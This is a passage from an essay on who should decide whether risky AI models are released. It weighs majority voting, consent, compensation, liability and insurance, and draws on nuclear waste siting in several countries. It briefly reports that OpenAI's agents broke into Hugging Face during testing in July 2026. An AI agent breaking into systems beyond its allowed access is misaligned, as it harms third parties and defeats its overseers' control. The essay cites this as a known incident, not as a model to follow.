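A majority can choose a ratio that suits itself and leave a minority to face the danger. Suppose that 60 of every 100 voters would benefit from a model and face little danger, so they vote for a ratio of 10. The other 40 run computer systems that criminals would attack, and they vote for 1,000. The majority wins, and the developer releases the model despite a 3% chance that it is dangerous. In the ABC News poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the US, and even more opposed them in their own communities, which suggests that people judge a burden differently when they would bear it themselves.

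A legislature can reduce this problem by limiting the risk to any one person, as British nuclear regulators do, so that no benefit to the majority can justify exceeding the limit. But the majority's representatives would usually set the limit too. People who think this protection is inadequate have a reason to prefer the consent account, which lets those exposed to a risk refuse it.

Critics also doubt that voters understand the technology well enough to decide. This is a good reason not to hold a referendum on whether a particular model can help someone build a biological weapon, but a weaker reason not to let voters choose the cost ratio, which depends on how they value safety and progress. Some evidence also suggests that people favour regulation even after hearing about its costs. CISSM (2025), a research centre at the University of Maryland, described a survey in which Americans were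 receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI.

Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the December 2025 poll, 28% wanted the industry to oversee the technology, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About three in five chose some part of government, but they disagreed on which.

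Some philosophers question whether justice requires democracy at all. John Rawls argued that people designing a society without knowing their own place in it would insist on equal political liberty. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, reply that such people would care a great deal about preventing existential catastrophe, and that democracy may not always be the best way to prevent it. For AI, this counts against democratic control only if some other arrangement would do better. Developers have a financial stake in releasing their systems, and a government that can't lose an election has less reason to listen to the people it endangers.

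Industry money could distort a legislature's choice even if voters' views were sound. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, argues that American democracy has successfully regulated risky technologies before, including railways and nuclear energy. But she also thinks political spending has distorted Congress so badly that popular bipartisan bills often don't get a vote. AI policy partly fits her description. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation in October 2026, while Congress had failed to agree on a law. Another possible cause is that legislators want rules but disagree about which ones. The Senate's 99–1 vote also shows that AI companies don't always get what they want. If industry influence is a reason to distrust Congress, it is a stronger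 reason not to let the companies set the ratio themselves.

Foreigners are harder to protect, because they can't vote. In the earlier example of a model that might kill 1,000 people, the ratio was 47 when each life was valued at $14.2 million. If only 300 of the victims were American, all the benefits went to Americans, and American voters counted only American deaths, the ratio would fall to about 14 and the decision threshold would rise to 6.6%. A model with a 3% chance of danger would then be released instead of withheld.

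Legislators could require an agency to count foreign deaths equally, but foreigners would depend on the legislators' goodwill. Other countries can refuse to let a company sell its model to their citizens, but that won't protect their hospitals from criminals who use the model somewhere else. Governments would need an international agreement to deal with these dangers.

### Restricting people on contested estimates

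Even a fair vote may not entitle a government to restrict people's freedom. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument about the risk of human extinction from AI. They say forecasters have neither a record of similar past events nor a well-tested theory to support an estimate of that risk, so their estimates are only personal judgements. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a programmer who loses access to a useful model is owed a better reason than another person's hunch about extinction.

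The obvious reply is that people exposed to a danger are owed a reason too. A government that allows a release because it thinks the risk is negligible also relies on an estimate that reasonable people can reject. A reader commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, made the related point that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful.

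Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state needs a better justification for restricting someone than for failing to protect someone. Otherwise anyone could demand a ban by imagining a catastrophe. They point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. They can fairly demand some evidence of danger, but that doesn't give developers a right to endanger other people. Liberal states already restrict drunk driving and the storage of explosives, even for people who are sure they would never cause an accident.

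The argument applies more strongly to some dangers than to others. Extinction has no track record, so people can reasonably disagree about its probability by a factor of a thousand. Cyberattacks do have a track record, and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a government could justify restricting similar tests by citing the break-in, which OpenAI had acknowledged.

A government can also justify a restriction when people disagree about the probability, if every reasonable estimate leads to the same choice, as the estimates from 1% to 8% did earlier at a ratio of 100. People who accept the ratio then have no reason to dispute the decision, even if they dispute the estimates. Voting can give people who preferred a different ratio a reason to accept the one that won, but it can't make a badly supported probability more reliable.

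### Governments that put speed first

Under President Trump, the US government has weighed false alarms more heavily than the polls suggest most Americans would like. CISSM notes that its 2025 AI Action Plan opposed regulation on the grounds that it would stop the US from becoming dominant in AI. In 2026 Trump resisted calls for a slowdown because he worried that China would gain an advantage, and he relied on a voluntary accord with the companies instead of legislation. Austin quotes an official at the Federal Trade Commission as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely", where SI stands for superintelligence.

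Competition with China can legitimately count as a cost of false alarms. Suppose withholding a safe model would lose $1 billion in benefits, and releasing a dangerous one would cost $100 billion. Officials should then withhold any model with more than a 0.99% chance of being dangerous. If they value the ground lost to China at another $9 billion, that threshold rises to 9.1%, and they would release a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous. The CBS News and Quinnipiac results suggest that many voters share the concern about China, but voters can't check how much weight officials give it unless the officials say.

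Trump won the 2024 election, which gives his administration the legal authority to make many such choices. It doesn't have to follow the polls, and a government that always did could never make an unpopular decision that turned out to be right. But Americans who voted for Trump also voted on the economy, immigration and much else, so his victory is weak evidence that they endorsed his approach to AI. By October 2026, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

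Elections can correct a government that misjudges what the public wants, but only if voters care enough about the issue. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails. Some of them would presumably still vote for an opponent whose economic policies they preferred.

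An elected government has a stronger claim to set the ratio when it explains how it weighed the two errors and puts the choice to the legislature. Austin complains that the administration's approach to AI came from neither a legislative choice nor a transparent process. The same complaint would apply to an elected government that banned new models without giving its reasons. Voters also can't reverse a catastrophe. A needless delay may cause deaths too, but voters can end it at the next election.

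## Asking the people at risk for consent and compensating them

A fair vote can still expose a minority to a danger it voted against. On the consent account, that minority has a claim the majority can't simply outvote. Some critics of AI companies also complain about a lack of consent. A Daily Maverick column in February 2026 quoted Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, who said that six people were deciding the future of eight billion "without their consent". The columnist wanted a public vote but admitted that he had no idea what question to put on the ballot.

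### A right that other considerations can override

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) restates his 2003 argument that everyone has a *prima facie* moral right not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm, such as damage to their health or property. A prima facie right holds unless something more important overrides it.

If nothing could override this right, it would forbid many ordinary activities. You could stop anyone from driving through your town, because their driving slightly raises your chance of dying, and they could stop you from heating your house with coal. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, cites Samuel Scheffler and others for the similar point that an unqualified right would drastically restrict everyone's freedom. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid this problem. Defenders of the right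 could say that it applies only above some probability of harm, or that it is not absolute.

Any particular limit on the probability of harm is hard to justify. In 1974, Robert Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates the right. He pointed out that people who believe in strict rights think stealing even a penny violates them, so they have no obvious threshold for small probabilities either. A regulator therefore can't use a right against risk to decide whether the limit for AI should be 3%, 0.1% or one in a million.

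Hansson instead holds that other considerations can override the right but not cancel it. Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right helps explain this. Someone who takes a stranger's property to save a life infringes the owner's right but doesn't violate it, because the taking is justified. They may still owe the owner repayment. Similarly, a developer that is justified in exposing hospital patients to a danger may still owe them a warning, protection or compensation.

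To find out what can override the right, Hansson proposes a condition for exposing someone to a risk, looks for its faults and revises it:

1. The benefits outweigh the risk, whoever receives them. This is ordinary risk-benefit analysis, and it lets a developer endanger one person for another's gain.
2. The benefits to the exposed person outweigh the risk to her. This would stop almost all traffic and technology, since a stranger's driving does her no good.
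3. As an alternative to the second condition, she and others run the same risk under an arrangement that benefits her. Everyone can now drive, but people can't exchange different risks. She couldn't accept fumes from a nearby factory in return for goods from a distant one that pollutes somebody else's air.
4. The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This allows such exchanges, but also a society whose lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be on its own.
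5. The system is also equitable, so she gets a fair share of its advantages.

The resulting criterion, which Hansson calls preliminary, allows people to expose someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". A developer would then have to justify exposing each particular person to the risk, whereas a risk-benefit analyst asks whether the risk itself is acceptable.

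### The 3% model under Hansson's criterion

In the earlier cost-benefit example, 1,000 lives were at stake if the model was dangerous and $300 million if it was safe, and release was the better choice when each life was valued at $8 million. Suppose the country has 300 million people, who all value their own lives at that rate. The totals are the same in each case below, but an individual's cost ratio depends on who bears the danger and who benefits.

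| Who bears the danger | Who benefits | Person | Cost ratio for that person | Decision threshold | Better off with release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | Everyone equally | Anyone | 27 | 3.6% | Yes |
| Everyone equally | Half the population, who use the model | A user | 13 | 7.0% | Yes |
| Everyone equally | Half the population, who use the model | A non-user | Infinite | 0% | No |
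| 100,000 hospital patients | Everyone equally | A patient | 80,000 | 0.001% | No |

In the last case, each patient has a 1 in 3,300 chance of dying in return for an expected gain of about a dollar. For the release to benefit them, the developer would have to pay each of them about $2,400 or make their hospitals safer. The payments would total $240 million, less than the $291 million that the release is expected to bring, so everyone could benefit. For a cost-benefit analyst, it is enough that the patients *could* receive this money, but Hansson's criterion gives them a claim to it, or to something else that makes the arrangement fair.

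How strict the criterion is depends on what counts as the "system". A non-user who loses from this release may gain from another, for instance if a later model helps to find a medicine she needs. If the system is a single release, the criterion is nearly as strict as Hansson's second condition. If it is the whole of modern technology, almost any release counts as working to almost everyone's advantage, and only the equity requirement still limits developers. Counting all AI releases over several years as the system is a reasonable compromise. A developer would then have to show that the same people don't lose each time.

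### Why medical consent does not carry over

Doctors normally need a patient's informed consent before treating her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes this requirement as giving a single non-expert a veto, even against the will of many others. A patient's refusal mainly affects her own treatment, but a single software maintainer who could refuse the release of an AI model would be deciding for everyone.

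If enough people are asked for consent, at least one will almost certainly refuse. If 10,000 maintainers are exposed and each independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is about 1 in 22,000.

Hansson also objects to using medicine's model of consent for groups because the people proposing a risk often can't identify everyone it affects. An AI developer, for example, doesn't know which hospitals criminals will attack. Hansson adds that consent limits people to accepting or rejecting a finished proposal, when they should help to shape it. Maintainers might not object to a release if they had a month to repair their software first. But he thinks informed consent may suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

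Even an individual's agreement may count for little if she has no good alternative. International radiation guidelines have allowed workers an average dose of 20 millisieverts a year, compared with 1 for the public, and defenders of the difference say workers know the risk and are paid more for it. Shrader-Frechette and Persson (2001), in *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection*, reply that people in dangerous jobs are often poor, with little education and few other job options. They cite studies from the early 1980s in which white, unionised, male, young and college-educated workers earned extra for dangerous work, and other workers did not.

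A company's terms of service raise the same doubt, since a user may not have read them or may need the product for her job. Even if she validly accepts a risk to herself, she can't accept one on behalf of a hospital patient who has never used the model.

### Tacit, collective and hypothetical consent

Some philosophers infer *tacit consent* from people's conduct, such as staying in a country and using its roads. The inference is plausible only if people know about the risk and could reasonably avoid it. A hospital patient can't escape an AI-assisted attack by not using AI, and she probably doesn't know which models companies have recently released.

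Under *collective consent*, a body agrees on behalf of everyone exposed, as when a town votes on a waste site. This could work where people at risk are already represented by organisations, such as hospital associations or the foundations that support shared software. These organisations could bargain for early access to a model or for help with repairs. But a majority could still outvote the other members, and many people at risk belong to no organisation.

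*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to under fair conditions, such as Rawls's, in which nobody knows their own place in society. Hansson objects that philosophers haven't found one rule for handling risk that everyone in this position would adopt. If people cared only about the worst outcome anyone could suffer, which is roughly Rawls's rule for choosing principles of justice, they would withhold the model if there were any chance of danger. If they maximised average welfare, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed, they would release it whenever a life was valued below $9.7 million. The cost ratio depends on which rule is chosen, and imagining that everybody consented doesn't change it.

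T. M. Scanlon asks instead which principles nobody could *reasonably reject*. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that only individuals' objections count and that the strongest objection prevails. Ten million people can't add up their slight discomforts to justify killing one person. Philosophers who apply Scanlon's test to risk disagree about when to measure the objection. Endörfer illustrates this with people who live under flight paths but never fly, and who could lose a limb to falling debris:

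- Johann Frick and others measure objections *ex ante*, before anyone is hurt. Each resident then has only a tiny chance of injury to complain about, which is a weaker objection than a passenger's loss of air travel.
- Others measure objections *ex post*, after the expected injuries. Somebody will have lost an arm, and this objection is stronger than any passenger's.

The *ex post* view seems to forbid air travel, which most people would find absurd. Sune Holm still defends the view. Erman and Möller (2018), in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, report his claim that Frick's case against it rests on an unsupported assumption.

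For AI, the two views differ most over dangers that are almost certain to harm someone. Endörfer thinks an injury should count in full on the *ex post* view only if it is *foreseeable*, meaning that at least one person is nearly certain to suffer it. A single release with a 3% chance of danger doesn't meet that condition. But if developers release 100 such models and the dangers are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one is dangerous. Someone who holds the *ex post* view could therefore tolerate a single release but reject a practice of releasing models with that level of risk.

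### Looking back from each possible future

A developer that can't get everyone's consent can at least check whether it could defend its decision afterwards. In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Hansson (2007) proposes that decision-makers imagine each way the future might go, look back from it, and ask whether they made the right choice given what they knew and valued when they decided.

Regret alone doesn't show that a decision was wrong. Hansson imagines a factory owner who decides against an expensive sprinkler system for a temporary building. If the building catches fire, the owner may regret the decision but still defend it, because a fire was unlikely and the sprinklers would have used up money needed elsewhere.

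The decision-maker should choose an option that is morally acceptable when judged from every possible future. If there is none, Hansson would compare how unacceptable each option looks from the future in which it is hardest to defend, and choose the least unacceptable. These judgments depend on probability, so a disaster that had a 3% chance is harder to defend than one that had a one-in-a-million chance.

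The table applies this to the 3% model, with invented scores from 0 (fully acceptable) to 10 (indefensible).

| Option | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it to everyone | 8: about 1,000 people die, and the company had given the hospitals no warning | 2: nobody dies, but the company exposed people without asking | 8 |
| Withhold it | 0: the company prevented the deaths | 4: users lose $300 million in benefits, which the company thought 97% likely | 4 |
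| Give hospitals and maintainers three months' early access, then release it | 3: fewer people die, and the company had helped them to prepare | 1: users wait three months | 3 |

Early access has the lowest worst score. Withholding the model could be the hardest option to defend if the facts were different. For example, if the model would speed up the discovery of an antibiotic and a year's delay would cause 5,000 deaths, the company would have to explain those deaths too.

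Hansson's method can help correct a bias in ordinary hindsight. After a missed danger, victims and investigators demand an explanation. After a false alarm, nobody may find out that the model was safe, so the company rarely has to defend withholding it. Hansson asks decision-makers to describe the same aspects of each possible future, which would make them consider both mistakes.

A company that uses the method still judges itself by its own values. A founder might score a general release 3 where a patient would score it 9. A developer could bring the method closer to consent by letting representatives of the exposed groups score the futures in which those groups suffer. Hansson offers no data on whether the method leads to better decisions. He observes that companies seldom defend an accident as an acceptable result of maximising total benefit, and usually express regret or blame somebody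 else.

### Paying for harm

Compensation could make exposure to risk fairer when a developer can't obtain consent. Nozick thought people may sometimes cross another person's boundaries without her permission if they compensate her fully, which means leaving her no worse off than if they had not acted.

Nozick also thought that some people deserve compensation for restrictions. If others forbid an epileptic to drive because he might cause an accident, they should compensate him for the disadvantage. Similarly, a patient who loses access to a useful model because of a false alarm might have a claim. Nozick limited the principle to activities that people generally engage in and that matter in their lives, so a developer of advanced AI probably couldn't use it to demand payment for an unreleased model.

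Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, explains why payment may not be enough. A thief who replaces a stolen bicycle makes up for the loss but has still committed a theft. A rich wrongdoer could also repeat the offence and pay each time. Peter Railton objected that compensation as Nozick describes it becomes "a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". Hayenhjelm adds that nobody can infer a person's consent from the payment she would probably accept, because this takes away her choice of when she knows enough to decide.

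Hayenhjelm thinks that compensation can repair a wrong if it expresses regret and apology. By this standard, an AI company would have to do more than pay. If it paid the victims of each break-in but kept testing its models in the same way, the payments would look like a fee for carrying on.

No payment can compensate someone who has died, and Thomson called such harms *incompensable*. A developer can pay the victim's family, or pay people in advance for running the risk, like the $2,400 for each hospital patient. But paying in advance can leave those who are injured with almost nothing.

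Endörfer argues that victims have a claim to compensation for the harm they suffer, not just for the risk they ran. In Endörfer's example, an Amish farmer who never flies loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people live under the flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury, so about ten injuries are expected. If losing an arm warrants $1 million in compensation, an airline could pay all ten million residents $1 each in advance or pay ten victims $1 million each. Either plan would cost $10 million, but under the first the farmer would get only $1 for his arm, which Endörfer calls callous.

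### Liability, insurance and companies that cannot pay

Courts can make a developer pay its victims, which changes the developer's own cost ratio. In the earlier example, a developer biased towards release stood to lose $0.3 billion from a false alarm and $3 billion from a missed danger, while other people stood to lose $97 billion from the missed danger.

| Developer's liability to others | Developer's cost of a missed danger | Cost ratio | Decision threshold | Choice at 3% |
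|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | 10 | 9.1% | release |
| Up to $5 billion | $8 billion | 27 | 3.6% | release |
| Full, $97 billion | $100 billion | 333 | 0.3% | withhold |

A legislature that caps liability therefore also influences the developer's cost ratio. Full liability can make the developer more cautious than the total costs justify. The developer would pay for all of a missed danger but bear only 30% of the cost of a false alarm, so it would withhold a model with a 0.5% chance of danger, even though the threshold based on everyone's costs is 0.99%. Higher prices could correct some of this by making users pay more of the cost of their own benefits.

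The third row assumes that the developer has $100 billion to lose. If the developer is worth only $3 billion, a missed danger bankrupts it whether or not it is liable, so its ratio stays at 10 and most victims get nothing.

Compulsory insurance could deal with this problem. If the chance of danger were 3%, an insurer covering the other $97 billion would have to charge at least $2.9 billion. A developer that expected to gain only $0.3 billion from the release wouldn't buy the policy, so it couldn't release the model. But the insurer would have to estimate the probability and be large enough to pay the claim, and Anthropic has told investors that it might not be able to insure itself against a catastrophic incident.

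Governments had a similar problem with nuclear power, and several limited the operators' liability. Supporters of the limits said that very large accidents were unlikely and that governments could provide relief. Shrader-Frechette and Persson ask why the industry needs protection from claims if accidents are so unlikely that the public doesn't need full cover. They also point out that relief was not guaranteed. They write that by 2001 the US government had not compensated most radiation victims, and give the example of 500,000 servicemen exposed to fallout from weapons tests.

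The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use smaller AI accidents to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes that would bankrupt them. Suppose a $3 billion company releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $97 billion of harm to others. If the catastrophe would bankrupt the company before it paid anything, the expected unpaid damage is $970 million. If models like this one also cause about ten smaller accidents that reveal the same kind of danger, a court could add $97 million in punitive damages to each award. The company would then face the expected cost of the catastrophe even if it never happened.

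Courts would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, the number experts dispute most. American law also usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An extra $97 million would be about 19 times the compensation for a $5 million accident. The proposal also gives developers little reason to be cautious about a danger whose first accident would be the catastrophe.

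Existing liability rules may not help every victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system may not need to prove that its maker was careless. But the directive covers only claims by individuals, not by companies such as Hugging Face. OpenAI's two-week training pause after the July 2026 break-in may have made another break-in less likely, but it didn't compensate Hugging Face. The public might never know if OpenAI also paid the company, because businesses often keep settlements confidential.

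### Whether the most cautious person decides for everyone

Critics of the consent account worry that it lets the most cautious person decide for everybody. If a release needs unanimous agreement, the person who gives missed dangers the most weight relative to false alarms sets the threshold, and one refusal can block the release even if that false alarm harms millions. Hansson accepts this objection to actual consent and says mutual vetoes would produce a "society of stalemates".

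Some lawyers judge a precaution by asking whether an average, reasonable person would take it if she bore all the costs and benefits herself. In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Hansson finds this test too lax, because most people's willingness to run a risk doesn't entitle them to impose it on someone who is unwilling. He argues instead that people exchange risks. A man who doesn't drive accepts the danger from other people's cars, and they accept the smoke from his wood stove. The man has a claim to a system that benefits him, but he can't veto each risk within it.

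This reply works better for traffic than for AI. Drivers endanger one another, but a hospital patient who doesn't use AI imposes no comparable risk on a developer, so she has to receive benefits or compensation in exchange for the risk she bears.

Hansson also leaves open who decides whether the system benefits each person at risk. In the first row of the table of patients and users, each person has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying and an expected gain of 97 cents. Anyone who values her life at more than $9.7 million is worse off by her own standards. Judging the benefit by her standards gives her back her veto, while judging it by the average lets the majority overrule her. The developer could offer cautious people more money, but then everyone would have a reason to claim to be cautious.

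Steigleder bases a different limit on two rights. People have a right that others not expose them to serious harm without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to do things that carry some risk for others. He argues that people must be free to impose some risks, because a general ban would restrict their freedom too much. Other risks need a special justification, because general permission would damage other people's well-being. A programmer probably doesn't need a special justification to write a website with a chatbot, but a company probably does need one to release a model capable of shutting down hospitals. A cautious person could then demand reasons for the release, but she couldn't stop the programmer.

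### What developers owe people they cannot ask

When a developer cannot get each person's consent, it can still identify the group that stands to lose most and improve that group's position before releasing the model. Some philosophers think regulators should permit a beneficial but risky activity only if nobody can expect it to leave them worse off. A developer could meet this condition by making the model safer, protecting the people exposed or paying them.

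Protecting people is often cheaper than compensating them. Suppose that early access to the model lets the hospitals repair their systems, so that a dangerous model would kill one of the 100,000 patients instead of 1,000. The payment needed to leave each patient no worse off would fall from about $2,400 to about $1.50. The developer would learn which repairs mattered by talking to the hospitals while it could still change its plans, but not by asking them for a yes or no at the end.

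The developer would also owe these patients an explanation of why they should bear the danger. The country's overall gain of $51 million doesn't explain that. A better explanation would include the estimated risk, what the company did to reduce it and how to claim compensation if the company was wrong. The company should publish this before the release, while patients and hospitals can still challenge it. If the company can't give the patients a reason they could reasonably accept, the consent account requires it to withhold the model or change the terms of release, even if most people would benefit.

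## What the siting of hazardous facilities shows

Governments were asking people to accept a danger for other people's benefit long before AI companies existed. A nuclear waste store serves a whole country, but the people living beside it bear most of the risk. They usually have a higher cost ratio than other citizens, because a missed danger could ruin their land or health, while a false alarm would do them little harm. Planners call choosing a place for such a facility *siting*. Officials have tried overruling residents, paying them and letting them refuse, so there is some evidence on how each approach works.

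### Overruling Nevada and bargaining in Massachusetts

In 1982 the US Congress told the Department of Energy to find somewhere to bury spent fuel from nuclear reactors. Five years later it told the department to study only one place, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. Nevada could object, but Congress could override the objection. The 1987 law also offered the state $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if it gave up its right to object, but Nevada didn't take the money.

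President George W. Bush approved Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a nuclear waste site in 2002, and the state's governor formally objected. The House of Representatives, in which Nevada had two of the 435 members, overrode him by 306 votes to 117, and the Senate followed in July. Nevada kept fighting the project in the courts and in Congress. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project the next year. The site still holds no waste.

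The stalemate has also been expensive. The department had promised to start collecting the fuel in 1998, and the government has paid electricity companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to do so. If the site would have been safe, that money is part of the cost of a false alarm.

More money would probably not have persuaded Nevadans to accept a nuclear waste repository. In *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people across the country. Opposition in Nevada did not fall significantly when they offered a yearly payment. Whether people would accept the site depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and how far they trusted the Department of Energy to manage it.

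Economists had proposed that whoever gains from a facility should compensate its neighbours, and Massachusetts based a 1980 law on this idea. A company that wanted to build a hazardous waste plant had to negotiate safety measures and compensation with a committee from the host town. The state gave the town money for technical advice, and an arbitrator could impose terms if the talks failed. Companies proposed several plants, but none opened. The town could bargain over the terms but had little power to refuse a plant, so residents who didn't want one on any terms had reason to fight the whole process. *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, Fiorino's 1989 review of writing on risk and democracy, describes a wider pattern of attempts to site hazardous waste facilities stalling in the face of intense local opposition.

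Negotiation has sometimes made a proposal more acceptable to local people. Shrader-Frechette (1990), in *Perceived Risks Versus Actual Risks*, describes a federal plan to store nuclear waste temporarily in Tennessee. The plan's net balance for the local area went from negative to positive after a citizens' task force was set up to work out safety measures, compensation and incentives. She counts this as a success, but the state government still opposed the plan and Congress cancelled it in 1987.

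### The Swiss survey

The best-known study of paying residents to accept a hazardous facility comes from Switzerland. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) tested Richard Titmuss's 1970 claim, made about blood donors, that paying people weakens their sense of civic duty. Economists such as Kenneth Arrow had assumed that payment would simply add to existing generosity.

*Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) describes a survey from spring 1993 in which interviewers asked 305 people in a candidate region for a nuclear waste store whether they would permit its construction in their own community. Of these, 50.8% agreed, 44.9% were opposed and 4.3% didn't mind where it went. The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident of the host community. They offered 2,500 francs a year to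 117 people, 5,000 to 102 and 7,500 to 86.

Acceptance fell to 24.6%, or from about 155 people to about 75. The sums were large, and at the highest rate a couple on the median household income of 5,250 francs a month would have received nearly three months' income every year. Yet the size of the offer had no significant effect. When the interviewers raised the offer for people who had refused, only one changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that a second survey, of 206 residents, found a smaller drop, from 41.0% to 27.4%.

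Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain the result as *motivation crowding-out*. A payment gives people a financial reason to agree, but it can also take away the satisfaction of doing their duty. If the second effect is larger, fewer people agree. Frey and Jegen add that payments weaken motivation when people feel controlled by them and can strengthen it when people find them supportive.

Their theory predicts that once the sense of duty has gone, larger payments should raise acceptance in the ordinary way, but larger offers in the Swiss survey didn't. That may be because each group had only about 100 people, so the survey could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in acceptance between the lowest and highest offers.

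There are other explanations for the fall itself:

- **The offer was a warning.** People may have reasoned that parliament wouldn't pay so much for something harmless. They would then have raised their estimate of the danger while keeping the same cost ratio.
- **The offer looked like a bribe.** A person can be willing to host the waste and still object to anyone buying her consent.
- **The order of the questions mattered.** Everyone heard the unpaid version first. Someone who had just agreed out of duty might have been embarrassed to agree again for money.
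- **The answers cost nothing.** Saying yes to an interviewer commits nobody to anything. Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013) sums up the finding as people accepting the waste when they are asked but not when they are paid, although the interviewers only described a payment.

The survey recorded what people said about an imagined offer, so it can't fully separate these explanations. Oberholzer-Gee and Kunreuther found a similar effect when they surveyed 509 township supervisors in Pennsylvania. A developer there had offered jobs, cash and property price guarantees to any township that volunteered for a radioactive waste store, but none did. Frey and Jegen report that supervisors expected a larger payment to win over some of their neighbours. After allowing for that, tripling the cash made the supervisors themselves 11 percentage points less willing to support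 the project.

Psychologists have argued for years about how common crowding-out is. One group reviewed the laboratory experiments and called crowding-out "largely a myth". Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied with a review of 68 experiments, which found that rewards reliably weakened people's interest in tasks they had enjoyed. Rewards did not have this effect on dull tasks, because people had no motivation to lose.

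That exception matters for AI. Swiss villagers knew that the waste already existed and that some community had to take it. A hospital patient probably doesn't feel a duty to help an AI company release a model, so a payment would destroy little goodwill. The more likely problem is the one in Nevada, where people distrusted the organisation in charge and money made no significant difference.

### Communities that could refuse

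Finland, Sweden and Canada let communities refuse to host a repository for spent nuclear fuel, and all three have found a site. England has tried a similar approach and is still looking for one.

| Country | Who could refuse | Main votes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | The municipal council | Eurajoki's council accepted by 20 to 7 in January 2000, and parliament approved by 159 to 3 in May 2001 | The operator applied for a licence to open the store in 2021 and began a trial run without spent fuel in 2024 |
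| Sweden | The municipal council, though the government may override it in exceptional cases | Östhammar's council accepted by 38 to 7 in October 2020 | The government approved the store in January 2022 and construction began in January 2025 |
| Canada | The host town and the First Nation | Ignace's council accepted in July 2024, after 77% of voters in a local poll were in favour, and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted to go ahead with site studies in November 2024 | The waste organisation chose the site on 28 November 2024, subject to assessment and licensing, and expects to open it in the 2040s |
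| England | Local councils | Cumbria County Council's cabinet voted 7 to 3 to leave in January 2013, and Lincolnshire County Council left in June 2025 | The search continues in Cumbria |

Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, began with studies in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå. Voters in Storuman rejected further work in 1995, with 71% against, and voters in Malå did so in 1997, with 54% against. SKB left both and concentrated on places that already had nuclear plants. By 2009 it had two willing candidates, Östhammar and Oskarshamn. The industry promised them up to 2 billion kronor between them, with three-quarters going to the one that *didn't* get the waste, so it was hard to describe the money as payment for accepting the danger. Swedish municipalities could also use money from the national nuclear waste fund to hire their own experts and inform their residents.

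Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to volunteer in 2010, and about twenty did. It narrowed the list over fourteen years, and a community could withdraw until it signed a final agreement. The other finalist, South Bruce in southern Ontario, voted in favour by only 51.2% to 48.8%. Wabigoon Lake's members agreed to detailed site studies, which is a smaller commitment than agreeing to host the waste.

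In England, the two borough councils closest to the proposed area in Cumbria wanted to continue in 2013, but the county council didn't, and the government had promised not to proceed without all three. In Lincolnshire, the waste agency first considered a former gas terminal near Theddlethorpe, then turned to farmland inland in January 2025. The county council withdrew five months later. A community's agreement means little if it can't also refuse, even when refusing ends the search there.

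Familiarity with the nuclear industry and trust in public institutions may explain the Nordic successes better than the veto does. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had reactors, so many residents worked in the industry or knew people who did, and institutional trust is high in both Finland and Sweden. Tampere University's *Press reporting on nuclear waste repository projects in Finland and France* describes a comparison of *Helsingin Sanomat* and *Le Monde* from 2005 to 2018, in which researchers linked differences in reporting to different political and media traditions. One of them, Markku Lehtonen, asked whether French-style watchdog journalism would backfire in Finland by undermining the trust on which Nordic democracies rest. An AI company that gave people a veto wouldn't immediately gain this kind of trust.

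Volunteers may also have few alternatives. Lehtonen (2015) raises this problem with the question "But do we have a choice?" Eurajoki gets most of its property tax from the nuclear industry, and a shrinking town may accept waste because nobody offers it anything better.

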